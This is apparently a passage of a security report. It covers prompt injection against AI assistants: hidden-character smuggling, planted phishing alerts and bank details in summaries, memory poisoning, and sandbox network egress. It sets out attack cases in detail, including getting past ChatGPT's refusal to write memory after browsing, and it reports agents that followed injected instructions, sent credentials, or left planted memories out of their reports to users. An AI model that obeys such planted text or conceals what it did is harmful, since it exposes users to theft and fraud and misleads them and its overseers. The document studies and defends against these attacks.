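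Later evidence also weakens the claim of infeasibility. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) reports that Google, like OpenAI, now uses its search index to limit which addresses its assistant displays or opens on its own. Checkmarx's result, which describes Gemini in October 2025, may therefore no longer hold. Rehberger did not think Microsoft's Copilots had a similar rule yet.

Microsoft's position is less clear. In a severity table for AI systems, it rates data theft by prompt injection as critical if it needs no clicks and as important, one level lower, if it needs one or more, so a one-click leak counts as a vulnerability. Yet in November 2025 Microsoft declined a report from Checkmarx about Copilot Chat, saying that the attack needed several unusual user actions, didn't work reliably and triggered warnings. That report concerned an image in a programmer's working environment.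 Checkmarx infers that Microsoft wouldn't fix the link version either, but Microsoft had fixed Logue's link only weeks before.

Scorers can disagree about whether the same flaw requires a click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored SearchLeak higher than Microsoft did because it assessed the flaw as needing no user interaction, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026).

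### Which assistants still read hidden text

The security company FireTail tested chat assistants with tag characters in September 2025, according to Cyber Security News. FireTail's *Peek a Boo Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) tests a related method that hides text in emoji.

| Assistant | Tag characters, September 2025 | Text in emoji, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Worked | Worked |
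| Grok | Worked | Worked at the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Worked | Failed |
| ChatGPT | Failed | Failed |
| Claude | Failed | Failed |
| Copilot | Failed | No result given |
| Meta | No result given | Failed |

Google took no action on the September report. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the company thought the attack could only be used for social engineering.

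These results are for chat products, and a model can behave differently elsewhere. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* described a programming tool that passed hidden instructions to a Claude model. The model followed them, though less reliably than visible instructions. Amazon fixed the tool. Rehberger knew of only one vendor, OpenAI, that filtered tag characters for outside developers as well, so a developer who builds on Claude can't rely on the protection FireTail saw in the Claude app.

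FireTail's tests also concern text going in. They don't establish whether any of these assistants would write hidden data into a link.

### What each defence can stop

The most dependable defence is not to display links. Amazon's fix for Q for Business, in place 25 days after Rehberger's report, replaced each address with the words "[URL not displayed]". This also removes links that users want, and Amazon later relaxed the ban. AWS's *Troubleshooting clickable links* describes clickable links to an answer's sources. These can be safe if the software takes each address from its own index of documents and the model only chooses which source to cite.

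Showing the full address reveals where a link goes even if its label is misleading. It helps against invisible characters only if the software shows them as the percent signs and digits that the browser will send. Ines would then see that the address contains something odd, though not what it is.

Stripping invisible characters stops an attacker from hiding data in them, but the filter has to cover more than Unicode tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* explains that 256 other invisible characters, the variation selectors, can each stand for one byte. Any two invisible characters are enough to encode text, with one for 0, one for 1, and eight in a row for each letter. Removing every invisible character from ordinary text would damage some emoji and languages written from right to left. Invisible characters are rarely needed in a web address, so the software can refuse them there.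 An attacker can still put the data in the address as visible text, and a hurried user may not notice it.

trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that this filter, like others, destroys evidence if it runs before the message is logged. The log viewer also has to display invisible characters as codes, since they wouldn't show up in plain text.

Warnings that depend on reputation are the weakest of these defences. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service has flagged as malicious, but Checkmarx notes that an attacker can register a new domain that the service has no record of. OpenAI's warning appears for any address missing from its public record, so it doesn't have this gap, but it still leaves the decision to the user.

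None of these link defences covers text that the user copies. If Ines pastes a paragraph of the assistant's summary into a reply to the stranger, any hidden characters go with it. She would see the recipient, read every visible word and press "send" herself without knowing about the hidden data. Even with the approval step that Microsoft uses for email drafts, invisible characters need to be filtered out before her approval can count as consent.

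## Replies that tell the user what to do

Even if the chat pane strips every link, image and invisible character from the assistant's replies, the stranger's email can still lead the assistant to end its budget summary with an ordinary sentence that says the auditors have changed banks and gives a new account number for this month's invoice. Ines then opens her bank's website and makes the payment herself. The assistant calls no tool to make the payment, and no program acts on the reply.

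### Whether a reply is an effect

The payment counts as an effect only if the reply caused it. There are two views on this.

The speech view treats the assistant's reply as speech and attributes the payment to Ines, who had time to think, could have telephoned the auditors, and chose to pay. People also act on what they read in letters and newspapers, and nobody attributes those actions to the letter or newspaper. An engineering argument also supports this view. Software can check a payment call by comparing the account number with a list. To check advice, it would have to decide whether each sentence is true and predict what the reader will do about it. No checker small enough to verify could do that, so a definition that includes advice gives designers a duty they can't fulfil. *Kairos*, the operating system monitor, leaves reply text out of its scope.

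On the proxy view, an attacker who controls a trusted assistant's words acts through the reader. Ines has the authority to pay invoices, which the stranger lacks. Like Hardy's compiler, she uses her authority on someone else's behalf without knowing it. She refused Friday's email because the approval prompt showed her an unfamiliar address. Now the same stranger's request reaches her through an assistant she uses every day, so she chooses freely but with a false belief about who is asking. The attacker also doesn't need to control any particular reader. If he sends the email to 10,000 people and one in a hundred obeys, he gets about 100 payments.

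The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, searched Google for a cruise line's telephone number. Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above the search results, gave him an impostor's number. Rivlin called it, gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. He mostly blames the scammers and himself, while the reporter largely blames Google.

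That is a disagreement about blame, which the definition of an effect doesn't settle. An event can have several causes, and one of them can be a person who should have known better. If the overview had shown the right number, Rivlin would have reached the cruise line, so his call to the impostor was an effect of the output. The speech view is still right that no gateway can judge advice in general. But planted advice differs from ordinary bad advice because an outsider wrote it and the display presents it as the assistant's own. Software can sometimes check where a sentence came from even when it can't check whether the sentence is true.

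Google's rewards for reporting flaws in its AI products are closer to the speech view. According to SecurityWeek, the company pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that modify a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for reports of attacks that steal sensitive data. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* adds that the programme excludes "content-related prompt injections". Phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy, qualifies only in narrow circumstances. A report that Gemini had told someone to pay a stranger would probably earn nothing.

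### False warnings in summaries

Researchers have been warning vendors about planted advice since at least June 2023, when Rehberger told Google that a document could make the AI feature in Google Docs display a scam message with a phone number to call. The flaw was still unfixed when he wrote about it in 2024. He also showed that an attacker can target one reader. Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to the user's name and job title, so text planted in an email can instruct it to change the summary only when, say, the chief executive opens the email.

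The best-known case dates from July 2025. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email with instructions in white or zero-size type, which the recipient couldn't see. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini's summary included a warning that someone had compromised their Gmail password, and gave a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so a mail filter that looks for those would miss it. Google replied that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). It also said that nobody had used the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. A month later, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Gemini recommend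 an investment the attacker had chosen.

In early 2026 the security company Permiso tried the same idea on Copilot. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* reports that the result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button refused when the planted text was obvious but became less predictable with longer, more realistic emails. Copilot's chat pane in Outlook was usually cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text after a normal summary. That text could imitate a Microsoft alert about an unrecognised sign-in. Permiso calls the danger "trust transfer", because people have learned to distrust emails but not the panel that summarises them. Microsoft completed its fix on 11 March 2026, seven weeks after the report.

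Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2026-26133, a severity score of 7.1 out of 10. Much of that score reflects the risk that Copilot could also put private data into a link in the false alert. The entry rates the possible damage to information integrity as low. If the misleading text were the only harm, the standard formula would give a score of 4.3.

Web pages can carry the same kind of instruction. In Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, a user in the Firefox browser asked ChatGPT to summarise a page. The reply contained a genuine summary followed by a notice that a new device had been added to the user's account. The display did not show that the notice came from the page. OpenAI's reporting programme marked Permiso's first report as not reproducible and a revised one as a duplicate.

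### How far people act on AI text

These demonstrations establish what an assistant will display. None of them tested whether a reader would obey.

At least one person has run a harmful command because it looked like an assistant's advice. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infected Mac that the security company investigated in December 2025. Its owner had searched for a way to free disk space and found a real ChatGPT conversation, which an attacker had created, shared publicly and pushed up the search results. The owner copied a command from it into the Mac's terminal and installed a program that steals passwords. The attacker didn't inject anything into the victim's assistant, but the victim faced the same decision that Ines would.

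*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the position argued, compared with a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

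Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. A reader who can't recognise a false claim in injected advice has to rely on knowing who made it.

The study doesn't measure how many people would obey a planted warning, and its results could overstate or understate that number. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A false alert at the end of a summary is only two or three sentences long and leaves no chance to answer objections. On the other hand, the researchers didn't tell participants whether their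 partner was a person or an AI, so the results leave out whatever trust people place in an assistant they know. The stakes were also low, and the participants were paid volunteers. The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a scammer only needs to persuade someone for the few minutes it takes to make a call.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed these topics said they had followed its advice. The figure was above 60% even for advice the researchers classed as high-stakes. These self-reports probably overstate how many people followed the advice, since 59.5% of a control group that had only discussed hobbies also reported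 following advice. The advice was also benign, because software removed harmful replies before anyone saw them.

People don't follow all advice, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But an attacker may not have to supply the reasons. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), planted content gives only a general direction, and the agent uses information about the user to generate reasons why it would suit them. The paper also measures whether users authorise the result, but its users are simulated. No study covered here has measured how many people follow injected advice from their own assistants.

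### What the figures on human checking measure

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives two figures that people could easily mistake for such a count. Both concern Claude Code, which originally asked the user's permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

Users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. But the 93% covers all requests, most of which were presumably harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, users could approve 930 whether they refuse all 10 or approve all 10. To measure attention, someone would have to mix known bad requests into the stream and count the ones users approve.

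In response, the company cut approval prompts by 84% by running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox that blocks the network by default. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more, so some have shifted their attention from single steps to the overall course of the work. Advice gets neither kind of supervision, because no prompt appears when Ines decides to believe a sentence in a reply.

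The other figure comes from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt and asked them to run it, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

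The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably the model carried out one prompt that appeared to come from its user, not how easily people fall for such an email. One employee did, and Anthropic doesn't say how many others, if any, received it. The exercise still matters for planted advice, because Ines could get a reply asking her to paste a paragraph into another agent. Defences inside the model look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, and once she pastes the paragraph, the stranger's instruction looks like her own. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files and network addresses the agent can reach would have stopped the theft.

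### Labels, separate voices and second routes

Rehberger observes that vendors usually respond with a notice that AI makes mistakes. Luettgau and colleagues told their participants to treat the advice with caution, and most reported following it anyway. Because every participant got the warning, we can't tell from the trial whether it had any effect, but an attacker could clearly still influence many people who had been warned.

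Vendors also try to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. Gemini may leave suspicious content out of a summary or decline to summarise, according to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*. Since July 2026, Microsoft has by default quarantined emails that its Defender service identifies with high confidence as prompt injection, for customers on its higher plans (Microsoft, 2026). Such filtering might have caught the Gemini email, but it would not have helped Rivlin, because the web pages that misled Google did not need to include instructions to an AI, only to repeat a false telephone number often enough.

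Marking the source of each statement addresses the attacker's main advantage, which is that planted text reaches the user in the assistant's voice. Figueroa proposes displaying quoted material separately from the assistant's own text and letting users ask why a line is there. Rehberger suggests highlighting text that comes from a source unchanged. Ordinary software has to produce these marks, because a model that has followed a planted instruction can also mislabel the result. Software can easily find exact matches for the details that scams depend on. For example, it could search the retrieved material for the account number in Ines's summary and display "this number appears only in an email from an outside sender". Exact matching works less well for a paraphrased instruction to change a setting, which may not match any source word for word.

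A label also shows only where a claim came from. Aurascape, a security company, found that scammers had planted false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university websites, and a label naming a university might make such a number more convincing. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) reported in March that the problem persisted. Two search specialists told The Washington Post that Google should take business numbers only from its vetted databases, and one said it should show no AI Overview for such searches. For phone numbers, using a vetted database seems better than labelling because a correct list exists.

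A mail program can also guard against false security alerts by showing its genuine ones in a part of the screen where the model can't write. It can tell users that genuine alerts never appear in a summary, as Figueroa recommends. Neither measure would protect Ines from the changed bank details, which look like ordinary business.

The dependable way to check a payment, command or security setting is to confirm it by a route the attacker doesn't control. Ines could call the auditors on the number in last year's contract before paying. The Washington Post's reporter found the number that fooled Rivlin in both Google and ChatGPT, so asking a second assistant would have seemed to confirm it. An independent route isn't always available. Rivlin had looked for a number in the cruise line's own app before he searched, and hadn't found one. A company can enforce the check by having its payment system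 hold any transfer to a new account until a second employee has called the supplier. That employee needs a number from records the assistant can't change, because if the assistant keeps its own notes on suppliers, the attacker's number may have been in them for weeks.

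## Memory writes and their delayed effects

Persistent memory is information that an assistant stores in one session and loads into later ones. It saves Ines from explaining every week who the auditors are, but it also lets the stranger influence later sessions. His earlier attempts could work only while the text of his email or web page was in the model's context. If the assistant saves his claim as a note, the note can mislead it weeks after that text has left the context.

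### How assistants store and load memories

Assistants store memories in three main ways, and a gateway learns something different about each.

| Form of memory | What writes it | What the gateway receives |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tool | The model, through a tool call | The call, if the tool runs behind the gateway |
| Automatic summary | A separate program that reads the conversation | Nothing |
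| Instruction file loaded at start-up | The model, through a file edit or a command | An ordinary file edit or command |

With a memory tool, the gateway can read the exact text before the assistant saves it, but if the vendor runs the tool on its own servers, as ChatGPT does with its memory, a customer's gateway never receives the call. For automatic summaries, a system such as Mem0 processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Instruction files are common in agents such as OpenClaw, which reads AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md when a session starts and can edit them while it works. The gateway can't distinguish such an edit from a change to an ordinary file, such as a shopping list, unless it can identify which files load at start-up.

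Anthropic lists four kinds of state that survive a session: product memory, the CLAUDE.md instruction files that Claude Code reads, mounted workspaces (user folders the agent can work in) and the state directories of scheduled and long-running agents. An injection that reaches any of them reloads each time the agent starts. Most users would call only the first "memory", and a settings page that lists saved memories may not show the other three.

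Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two formulas:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In the first session, the input U consists of the user's request and any attached material. The writer W derives new memories from U and adds them to the store M. In a later session with a new input U′, the retriever R selects memories from the enlarged store M′, and the model G uses them to produce the output y. The attacker's document is part of U, which isn't an input to the later session. A gateway in that session can therefore compare y with the user's current request, but not with the document behind the memory.

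### One false memory, from web page to email

Suppose the stranger posts a comment under an article on audit rules, saying that Ines's auditors now receive client documents at a new email address. The address contains the firm's name, but the stranger controls it.

1. On 3 March Ines asks her assistant to summarise the article. The summary is accurate and doesn't mention the comment.
2. The assistant also calls its memory tool to save a note with the auditors' "new" address. The gateway finds a permitted tool, no private data and no outside recipient, so it allows the call.
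3. On 24 March, in a new chat, Ines asks the assistant to send the draft accounts to the auditors. The application loads the note, and the model puts the stranger's address in the recipient field.
4. The gateway pauses and shows Ines the email. She sees the message she has just asked for, with the right attachment and a plausible address, and approves it.

Unlike the email Ines refused earlier, this one is her own request, and only one detail is false.

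Approving actions one at a time works poorly against this attack. On 3 March a reviewer could have traced the note to an anonymous comment, but saving a contact looked harmless. On 24 March, when the harm was about to happen, nothing on the screen connected the address with the comment. The assistant had also rewritten the comment in its own words, which *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls laundering because the rewritten note reads like the agent's own harmless memory.

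*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested attacks of this kind sent by email and calendar invitation, including a message that falsely announced a colleague's new address. Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, the agents stored the attacker's text in about 98% of tests, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60%.

A stored sentence can influence an agent even if nobody has told the agent to obey it. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin et al., 2026) added a made-up office convention to an OpenClaw agent's memory, saying that each document should include a short risk review. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 tasks, and in none when the convention was absent. Two remedies helped, but both require the user to foresee the problem. An explicit instruction from the user reduced the number to zero, and a general rule in memory against unrequested additions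 reduced it to four.

### ChatGPT in 2024 and Gemini in 2025

In 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, Rehberger tested whether a stranger could write to it through injected text. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how this worked with both a connected Google document and an uploaded image. One injection could create dozens of false memories, and another could delete all the user's stored memories.

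Writing memories through web pages was harder, because ChatGPT at first refused to call the memory tool after browsing. Rehberger got past the refusal a few times, for example by having a page ask for an image first and a memory second. He concluded that the protection depended on the model's judgement rather than a fixed rule, as he had suspected. The main sign of a write was a "Memory updated" notice above the reply, which the user could click to read the change. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because an outsider had altered data in the user's profile that would affect every later conversation.

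His next case, in February 2025, used the user's own reply as the trigger. Google's Gemini generally declined to use sensitive tools while processing untrusted material. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger asked Gemini to summarise a document about Einstein that contained planted instructions. An attentive reader could see in the summary that Gemini would save false facts about the user if the user answered "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary ended by offering to say more about Einstein. Rehberger answered "yes", and Gemini recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

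The user answered "yes" to a question about Einstein, and Gemini took it as permission to save the memories. The attack was designed to work with "no" as well. Asking for consent in the conversation itself has this weakness because injected text can change what the user's next word appears to authorise. A separate button beside the exact text of the proposed memory avoids this problem.

Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. The attack worked only if the user kept chatting, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information. But a user who has just agreed to hear more about Einstein has little reason to check what was saved. Rehberger had reported the underlying technique to Google more than a year before he reported its use on memory.

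### Links that plant product recommendations

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to write to the memory of people's AI assistants for marketing. Their websites and emails contained "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

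These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. The study shows that legitimate businesses consider the technique worth trying, but its sample consists of links in email, so it doesn't show how common the buttons are on the web.

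The buttons also complicate any defence that relies on knowing a memory's source. The prompt appears where the user normally types, so the software may record the user as its author. To label the prompt correctly, the assistant has to attribute it to the link until the user has read it and chosen to send it.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "sleeper memory poisoning" for an attack in which a document plants a false memory that has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. They separately measured how often assistants wrote such memories, recalled them and acted on them.

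In this study, the attacker controls one document and has no access to the memory store or the later conversation. To find a reusable wording, the researchers had one language model propose templates and analyse why some of them failed. They tested the candidates on a substitute model, then chose the best on two further models. An attacker can also reword the false memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask, because many systems retrieve memories by similarity.

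The main test paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations. In 500 of these, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was meant to change an agent's actions, for instance by making it upload files to an outside address. The table gives the results for these 200 and for later tasks on related subjects.

| Model | Written with a memory tool | Written by a separate manager | Recalled in a related task | Acted on once recalled |
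|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

Each percentage in the last column applies only to memories that the assistant has already stored and recalled. An attack has to succeed at all three stages, so its overall chance of success is roughly the product of the three rates. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a memory tool, this gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037, or about 4%. Pulipaka and colleagues estimate end-to-end rates of 3% to 66% for related agent tasks, depending on the model, and 41% to 74% for memories about preferences and beliefs.

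When the later task was unrelated, the separate manager recalled 13% to 18% of the action memories, and the models acted on 6% to 17% of those they were given. Recall was much higher with a similarity search that always returned the five closest memories, which included the false one at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. An assistant that loads every memory into every chat will also load the false one.

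The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all the false memories in a set-up modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in set-ups modelled on Claude and Gemini. The table therefore compares combinations of model and software.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. These results show that the products were vulnerable, but not how often a new attack would work, because the attacks came from a set that had already succeeded in the earlier tests.

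The defences they tested against memory writes were mostly instructions to the model. On the preference and belief memories, a plain instruction not to save anything from outside content stopped every attack on Gemini, but GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8%. An automatically refined version of the instruction cut the rate to 6.2% or lower on all six models. When the attackers developed a new template against that defence, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%. Marking outside text with tags and adding a strict reminder worked on most models, but DeepSeek still stored 78.8%. This protection works only while the model complies, as with the prompt warnings that Lan and colleagues tested on web requests.

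### What the defences cost the user

Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test user review, deletion or editing based on a memory's source. Evidence on these measures has to come from elsewhere, and some of it is limited.

A notice is the defence that takes the least effort from the user, who only has to glance at it, but it fails when nobody is watching. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, attacked personal agents with a single email meant to plant a false memory. Such agents can check the inbox on a schedule and contact the user only if something meets a preset condition. In 87.5% of 56 cases in these background runs, an OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.4 stored the false memory, left it out of its visible messages and acted on it in a later session.

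Zhang and colleagues also tested a cautious user who was present and asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The full attack then succeeded in 1.8% of cases, compared with 75.0% without that request. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the report helped only if the user then deleted the memory. The model under attack also writes the report and may not mention the attack. In another agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reply gave no sign of the attack in 25.0% of cases. A notice from the software that saves the memory is more dependable. After a background run, the user also needs a list of everything saved during the run.

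Confirmation goes further by saving the memory only after the user agrees. It interrupts the user for each memory, and approval fatigue makes every extra prompt less effective. The user may also not know whether the memory should be saved. If the assistant asked Ines on 3 March whether to save the auditors' new address, she might well say yes.

The security company Forcepoint proposes asking the user less often. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, Forcepoint's design scores each proposed memory for risk. Wording meant to shape future behaviour raises the score, as does a contact or web domain the assistant hasn't encountered before. Bank details and security contacts get extra weight whatever their source. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the software holds the new one until the user confirms it. That check would probably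 catch Ines's note if the real address were already in memory, and the prompt could show her both addresses. TechRadar reports no test results for the design.

A stricter rule forbids memory writes once the session has read anything untrusted. Rehberger recommends the same rule for automatic tool calls in general. If ordinary code enforces the rule for the rest of the conversation, it stops the document attack on ChatGPT and the delayed write in Gemini, because a later "yes" from the user doesn't lift the ban. The rule must also cover automatic summaries, or untrusted text will enter memory through them.

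The rule is very restrictive for an assistant whose main job is reading mail. After the assistant has read one outside message, Ines can't have it remember a deadline from that message, or even that she prefers short summaries. She would have to open a new chat or type the memory into a settings page. If the agent checks her inbox before doing anything else, the rule would prevent nearly all automatic learning.

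Source labels try to keep that learning. The simplest way to use them is to rank memories from trusted sources higher, and Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found that this either did almost nothing or did far too much. The system scored each memory mainly by its similarity to the question and by the trust level of its source:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Trust was 0 for outside material and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A trusted memory ranks above a false one only if the false one's advantage in similarity is less than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, which is 0.175 with the default weights for trust (w_t = 0.15) and similarity (w_s = 0.60). The false memories were worded like the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the trust labels made no measurable difference.

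With w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, the margin grew to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%. But when the correct answers came from outside material, the assistant retrieved none of them, and accuracy without an attack fell from 86% to 4%. Ines's assistant would then keep notes from her mail but almost never use them. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much retrieved material comes from outside sources, but has not built such a system.

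ZoneClaw, a system by Ma and colleagues, uses labels to restrict what a memory may do. It keeps outside claims in a low-trust area for reference. The parts of the agent that plan and carry out tasks can't read that area, and a separate process moves a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against material the attacker can't edit. In tests with four models, this reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 to 6, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. The restrictions come from each part's prompt and list of tools, and the operating system doesn't enforce them. The system also delays legitimate updates. If the auditors change their address and announce it by email, the assistant can't use the new one until Ines or a trusted record confirms it.

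Any such system depends on labelling each memory's origin correctly. Software has to attach the label when it saves the memory, based on what the session has read, because a model that summarises a web page may leave out the source. Karunanidhi notes that an attacker can also disguise a claim's origin by having a trusted tool repeat it or by planting false confirmation elsewhere.

Expiry deletes memories after a set time. Its main limit is that a false memory can be used before it expires. None of these studies measured expiry, but a simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose Ines writes to the auditors once a week on average, at random times. The chance that she writes at least once within T days is 1 − e^(−T/7). A false address that lasts 30 days therefore has a 99% chance of being used, and one that lasts seven days has a 63% chance. Expiry works better against false memories that are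 rarely used, such as whom to call when a flight is cancelled. It also deletes genuine memories, so Ines would have to repeat her preferences every week or month. An attacker can also plant the same claim again.

A classifier can screen memories at the start of a session, just before they can influence the model. Anthropic expects such classifiers to become more common. They can cover all four kinds of surviving state, however the text got there, but they have to finish before any configuration file in a workspace runs code. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences applied when a memory is written become much less effective against less direct attacks, such as those that combine several memories. A screen that reads the whole store could examine those memories together.

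Torres and colleagues tested a screen that checks each memory when the agent retrieves it, together with a strict policy on what the agent may save. The combination reduced the attack success rate to below 12% on average with three of the four models, and to 20% with Llama 3.1 8B. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. Answer quality fell only slightly in the memory system they examined most closely, but the defence also makes the user wait for extra model calls and occasionally rejects a genuine memory.

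Screens are much worse at catching plain false statements. The filter in Karunanidhi's system caught 83% of a standard set of injections, but it refused none of 360 invented facts, such as the wrong number of music playlists. Those facts made up 1.2% of the stored memories and reduced the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. The filter ran when the system saved the memories, but running it later would not reveal which number was right. Likewise, a screen that checks the auditors' false address on 24 March has no more information than the gateway had on 3 March, unless the note still records that the address came from a comment under an article.

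## Network access from code sandboxes and through allowed domains

Ines asks the assistant to check whether the redundancy payments in the spreadsheet fit the budget. The model writes a short Python program to add them up and calls a tool named run_code to run it. The gateway allows the call because the program will run in a sandbox, where it can't delete her files or change her settings. But if the stranger's paragraph has influenced the model, the program can also send him the spreadsheet.

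### One call with many effects

The effect of a send_email call is clear from its arguments, which contain the recipient, subject and text. The argument of run_code is a program, whose effects depend on what happens when it runs. A three-line loop can make a thousand web requests. The program can also start other programs or download more instructions, so the harmful code may not be in the text that the gateway approved. Reading the program first would catch crude attacks, but David and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will attempt a forbidden action.

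Rules for other tools don't restrict code running in the sandbox. For example, the operator may have limited the assistant's fetch tool to five addresses, all from search results, but a program that opens its own connections doesn't use that tool.

The program may also contain code that neither Ines nor the model wrote. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, counts more than 270 third-party packages in the Code Interpreter of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs code for companies' agents. A package that an attacker had tampered with could open a connection as soon as a program loaded it. In its demonstration, BeyondTrust instead put the harmful instructions in a data file that the agent was analysing, and the model copied them into its program.

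Few users could judge such a program from an approval prompt. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a mode of Claude Code that runs commands inside a sandbox without an approval prompt. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every process a command starts, including ones not named in the command. The sandbox replaces the approval prompt for these commands, so its network rules determine whether data can leave.

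### How sandboxes restrict traffic

The strictest rule allows no egress, meaning no network traffic leaves the sandbox. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), OpenAI's Codex has network access off by default in the mode that lets it edit a project. The user can turn it on with a list of permitted domains, or with an older setting that opens every destination. Programming agents often need a network to install packages that other people publish, while a program that only adds up a spreadsheet doesn't need one.

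A network access setting called "None" can still leave some paths open. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes None, Trusted, Full and Custom access levels for Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers. At None, the session can still contact Anthropic's model service. Traffic to GitHub goes through a separate proxy, and traffic to connected tools goes through Anthropic's servers. An operator who chose None might not know that these paths exist, although they have their own controls.

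When an agent needs some internet access, operators usually route its traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which passes on only traffic to destinations on an allowlist. The proxy checks connections whether or not a tool call declared them. Default access varies widely by provider. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, gives each sandbox full internet access unless the customer restricts it. Docker's *Local policy* has users choose among an open preset, one with a ready-made allowlist and one that starts with no permitted destinations.

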